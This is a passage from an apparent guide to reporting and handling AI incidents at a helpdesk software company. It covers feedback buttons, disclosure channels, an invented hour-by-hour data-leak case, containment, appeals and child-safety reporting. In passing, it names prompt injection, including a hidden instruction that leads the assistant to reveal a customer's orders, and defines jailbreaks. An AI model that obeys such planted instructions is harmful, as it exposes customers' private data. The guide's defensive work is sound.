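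Outside researchers are best at finding new ways to steal data, as the Copilot and Agentforce cases showed. The model provider can notice a stolen key or an attack it has seen at other companies, but its alerts may identify only a request.

### Why a thumbs-down is weak evidence

In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant rated only 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that 34.6% of those who hadn't given feedback didn't know they could.

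Ratings also measure satisfaction more than harm, and users who provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive have little reason to complain about it. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a 2022 dataset in which users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2% of a chatbot's messages, mostly for nonsense or off-topic replies. They marked only 0.1% of messages as inappropriate, although about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial by the study's measure.

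Nam and colleagues also used a language model to detect praise or frustration in users' next messages. It found one or the other in about 8% of turns, and its labels matched human labels 75% of the time. A helpdesk company could search for follow-ups such as "that isn't my order", but these still only show what customers think happened, and the search would miss anyone who leaves after the first reply.

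A better button lets the customer choose a reason, such as "wrong amount", "offensive" or "someone else's information". Choosing the last should alert a person immediately. The software can attach the trace ID, which links to the log record, so the customer only has to explain what happened and what she expected.

People reporting from outside the product have to supply more information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI developers need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the location, but most forms ask only for the model's name. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. This is especially useful for dates, because a fault often begins before anyone notices it.

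### Where to report bad model behaviour

At NIST's workshops, one attendee asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities? Unclear still." The two are hard to separate. If a hidden instruction makes the helpdesk assistant reveal a customer's orders, that is a problem with the model's behavior, but it is also a security vulnerability, because the search tool gave the model access to orders it didn't need. Rao and colleagues also recorded uncertainty about what to do after detecting an anomaly.

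Companies' own policies add to the confusion. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that addressed AI flaws, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, 45% accepted harmful output and 27% accepted jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Someone who makes a chatbot produce racist insults may therefore find that the security team won't accept the report and no other team has invited one.

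Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three allowed anonymous reports. They propose FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required fields. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine the remaining questions, and they can send the finished report to several developers and databases at once. The team tested early versions with security researchers but hasn't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

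Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists calls from Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network for an AI version of CVE, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw an identifier. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using its permitted access. NIST plans separate work on cyberattacks against AI and on AI misuse and malfunction. This work should help responders, but keeping the two areas separate could preserve the division that confused the workshop attendee.

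The helpdesk company can avoid the problem by accepting every report at one address and sorting them itself. It should promise in its disclosure policy not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and give them a fictional shop to test so that they don't touch real customers' data. If it pays a bounty, it should pay for the effect, such as reaching another customer's orders, regardless of the method. It should also ask researchers how many attempts the attack took, so that an employee doesn't dismiss the report after failing to reproduce the attack a few times.

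If the same trick works on the model without the helpdesk's software, the company also needs to report it to the model provider. Anthropic's help index, *Safeguards*, lists public vulnerability reporting and a model safety bug bounty separately, so the company should find out in advance which one it needs.

Public incident databases are useful for finding new test cases. They can't show how common a problem is because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they contain only what people have publicly reported or volunteered. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses. The helpdesk company should keep its own list of near misses, including wrong refunds that an employee stopped at the approval screen.

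### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose the company updates its order search so the assistant can find a customer by name as well as by account. The times and numbers below are invented.

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:00 | | The company releases the new search |
| 17:25 | | The assistant sends its first reply containing a stranger's orders |
| Tuesday, 09:10 | Report | A shoe-shop customer presses "someone else's information" |
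| 09:25 | Confirm | A reviewer opens the trace and finds another customer with the same name |
| 09:35 | Rank | The reviewer gives the case the highest severity and calls the on-call engineer |
| 09:50 | Contain | The engineer saves the settings and logs, then switches off order search for every tenant |
| 10:00 | Investigate | The team checks every order search since Monday's release |
| 11:30 | | It has found 46 wrong replies at nine tenants |
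| 12:00 | Notify | The company writes to the nine tenants |
| 13:30 | Repair | The engineer restores the old search and reruns the 46 tickets |
| 14:30 | Restore | Order search returns for 5% of customers |
| 16:00 | | It returns for everyone |

If each of the 46 recipients had only a 2% chance of reporting the fault, like the feedback rate in the Google study, there would have been a 39% chance that nobody reported it. People are probably more likely to report a stranger's address than an unhelpful answer, but the company was still lucky that someone did.

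#### Confirming and ranking

The reviewer could confirm this case from one trace, but a complaint of bias usually needs more evidence. If a customer says the assistant refused her refund because of her broken English, her trace may show only the refusal. The company should check whether the refusal was correct, then run paired tests and compare refund rates before it closes the complaint.

Severity should depend on the harm, how many people it could reach and whether it is still happening, rather than on a detector's score, which measures only how suspicious a conversation looks. The helpdesk company could use three levels. Somebody would respond within 15 minutes, at any hour, to continuing leaks, large losses or danger to a person. Limited harm that has stopped would get attention the same day, and minor faults would go into a weekly review. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics'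 *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* allows one hour for the immediate response, which begins with notifying the AI system's owner.

#### Containing the harm

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks and recommends a short-term containment plan for every system before launch. Microsoft's incidents support acting before the full repair is ready. Code bugs caused 21.5% of its serious AI incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of all the serious incidents with a code fix. They returned to an earlier version in 15.2% and improvised a fix in 22.4%.

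The helpdesk company's main choices each have a cost:

| Action | When it helps | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one tool | The harm depends on that tool | Staff must do the task by hand |
| Return to an earlier prompt, tool or model | A recent change caused the fault | Later improvements disappear, including security fixes |
| Revoke credentials | Someone has stolen a key or login | Every service that uses the key stops until it gets a new one |
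| Suspend a user | One person is causing the harm | An innocent person may lose access if a thief used the account |
| Pause one tenant | The misuse or poisoned files are confined to that tenant | All its customers lose the assistant |

If 40% of conversations need an order search, switching it off for six hours sends about 3,300 conversations to human staff, or about seven per tenant on average. Large shops would have many more, but stopping the leak is well worth the extra work. If the cause had been a poisoned ticket, the company would also have had to remove that ticket before turning the search back on.

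The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) advises making forensic copies before containment. This is easy when the logs are already safe and saving the current settings takes seconds. If a full copy would take an hour while other people's order details kept leaking, the company should stop the leak first. Brennen also asks organisations to decide when to keep watching an attacker instead of intervening. A helpdesk company should rarely keep watching, because that would put other people's data and money at risk.

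#### Finding the cause and telling tenants

Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework from *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that distinguishes a system's own properties, its context (such as tool access) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request). Here, the search returned two customers with the same name, and the model picked the wrong one. A better prompt might make that error less common, but the old search prevents it because its code returns only the ticket author's orders.

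The team also has to explain why no alert went off. The company had an alert for orders that didn't belong to the ticket's author, but the new search left the owner field blank, and the alert's code counted a blank as a match. To find the 46 wrong replies, the investigators had to look up each order's owner in the order database.

The SaaS company should send shops a first notice before it knows everything. The notice should list the affected conversations, describe what the company has switched off and separate facts from estimates. Under the GDPR, the company must tell the shops about a personal data breach without undue delay. A shop then normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the shop must also tell those people.

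#### Adding the case to the tests

The company adds two tests to the set every release must pass. In the first, two invented customers share a name. In the second, the search returns an order with no owner, and the alert must go off. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a blameless review within one to two weeks that gives every improvement an owner and a deadline.

Its framework lists bias as a type of AI incident, but all six of its sample playbooks cover attacks. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those cases predate today's assistants, and news coverage influenced which cases were included. Still, a company that prepares only for attackers would have had no plan for Monday's release. Such a company should also write playbooks for wrong refunds and for bias.

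### Fairness to the accused

Suppose six of the 46 replies went to one person, who had written under four different names. He may have discovered the fault and used it to collect strangers' orders, or he may be an office assistant who handles his colleagues' parcels. The company can block his access to order details while a staff member checks, which protects other customers without treating him as a thief.

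Penalties should rise with the harm and the strength of the evidence. A first case of free riding might lead to a warning, and repeated spam might lead to a limit on outgoing emails. Clear phishing justifies immediate suspension, followed by a quick human review. In less urgent cases, a person should review the evidence before any suspension. At the 4.3% precision calculated earlier, automatic suspension would punish about 22 innocent people for every guilty one.

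The notice should name the rule and describe the conduct in enough detail for the person to respond, without explaining how to evade the detector. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they suspend an account for breaking their terms, and a helpdesk that stores tenants' correspondence is probably a hosting service. If the accused is a tenant's employee, the company should give the tenant the facts and avoid calling the employee a fraudster, because the employee could lose their job over the accusation. The company also needs a second contact at each tenant in case the administrator is the suspect.

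Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal. Anthropic's reversed bans show that appeals find mistakes. The helpdesk company should add each reversed case to the harmless examples it uses to test its detectors. It should also track how long appeals take, because a shop that was cut off by mistake has no service until its appeal succeeds.

### Child sexual abuse material

Most evidence rules in this process don't apply to child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues warn that even possessing it or submitting it as evidence may be illegal, and they found that few reporting systems explain what to do. FLARE-AI's form begins with a question about such material and directs people to the proper authorities instead of letting them continue.

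If somebody attaches such an image to a shoe-shop ticket, the employee who opens it must not download, forward or screenshot it. A control in the product should hide the image from everyone except one or two trained people and prevent its automatic deletion. It should also keep the image out of ordinary review queues, detector training and test sets. Red-teamers must never try to generate such material to see whether the assistant allows it.

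US law requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. They must preserve the reported contents securely for a year, but the law doesn't require them to search for such material. Other countries have different rules, so the company should get legal advice and register with NCMEC or its local hotline before it needs to make a report. The company may have to delay its usual notice to the accused, because the notice could warn a suspect.

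OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends perceptual hash matching for products that accept images. The software turns each image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of known abuse images, which works even if the file has been resized or compressed. The company needs the matching software and a list of fingerprints, and detecting abuse images that aren't on the list requires a separate classifier. OpenAI's Moderation API can't replace these tools because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

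### Measuring the response

In the order-search incident, time to detect was 15 hours and 45 minutes, from the first wrong reply at 17:25 to the report at 09:10. Time to contain, from the report to the switch-off, was 40 minutes. Investigators often have to correct the time to detect when they find earlier cases. As in red-teaming, an average leaves out problems nobody has found. The company should report the median and the worst case.

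A company needs to track both how many cases are waiting for review and how long the oldest has waited. If 2,600 flags arrive each month and the reviewer can check 2,400, then after six months 1,200 are waiting, which is half a month's work for the reviewer. A company that closes the easy cases first can keep the count low while a difficult complaint of bias waits for months.

The share of incidents first found by outsiders shows how much the company's own monitoring misses. If customers or researchers found 5 of last year's 12 incidents, the share is 42%, but with so few incidents the underlying rate could be from about 15% to 72%. A rise can also reflect better reporting, if the company has just made its report button easier to find. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. The helpdesk company could count one incident per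 cause and record separately that this one affected 46 conversations.

### Who does the work in a small firm

The Coalition for Secure AI's response team includes machine-learning engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, business staff and communications specialists. A firm with 60 employees can't assign a person to each role. It could make its head of support responsible for reports and appeals, use its on-call engineers for containment, and keep its full-time reviewer on flags. A founder can write to tenants, and an outside lawyer can advise on breaches and illegal content. Each of these people needs a trained substitute.

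During an incident, one person should lead and keep the timeline while another makes the technical changes. The on-call engineer should have permission to switch off any tool without asking, because this is easy to reverse and waiting for a founder to wake up could expose more customers.

Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four full-time employees, not counting cover for holidays and illness. A small firm will probably have nobody reading flags at night, so it has to rely on hard limits in code during those hours, with alerts that wake somebody only for the most serious cases. It might also avoid releasing a new search tool late in the afternoon, when few staffed hours remain to catch problems.

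The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an invented incident. Once a year, the company should also switch off a real tool at a quiet hour to check that the switch works and that tenants' staff know what to do. Reviewers who may see abuse images need training and psychological support. OpenAI points small companies to the Tech Coalition's free Pathways programme for help setting up child-safety work.
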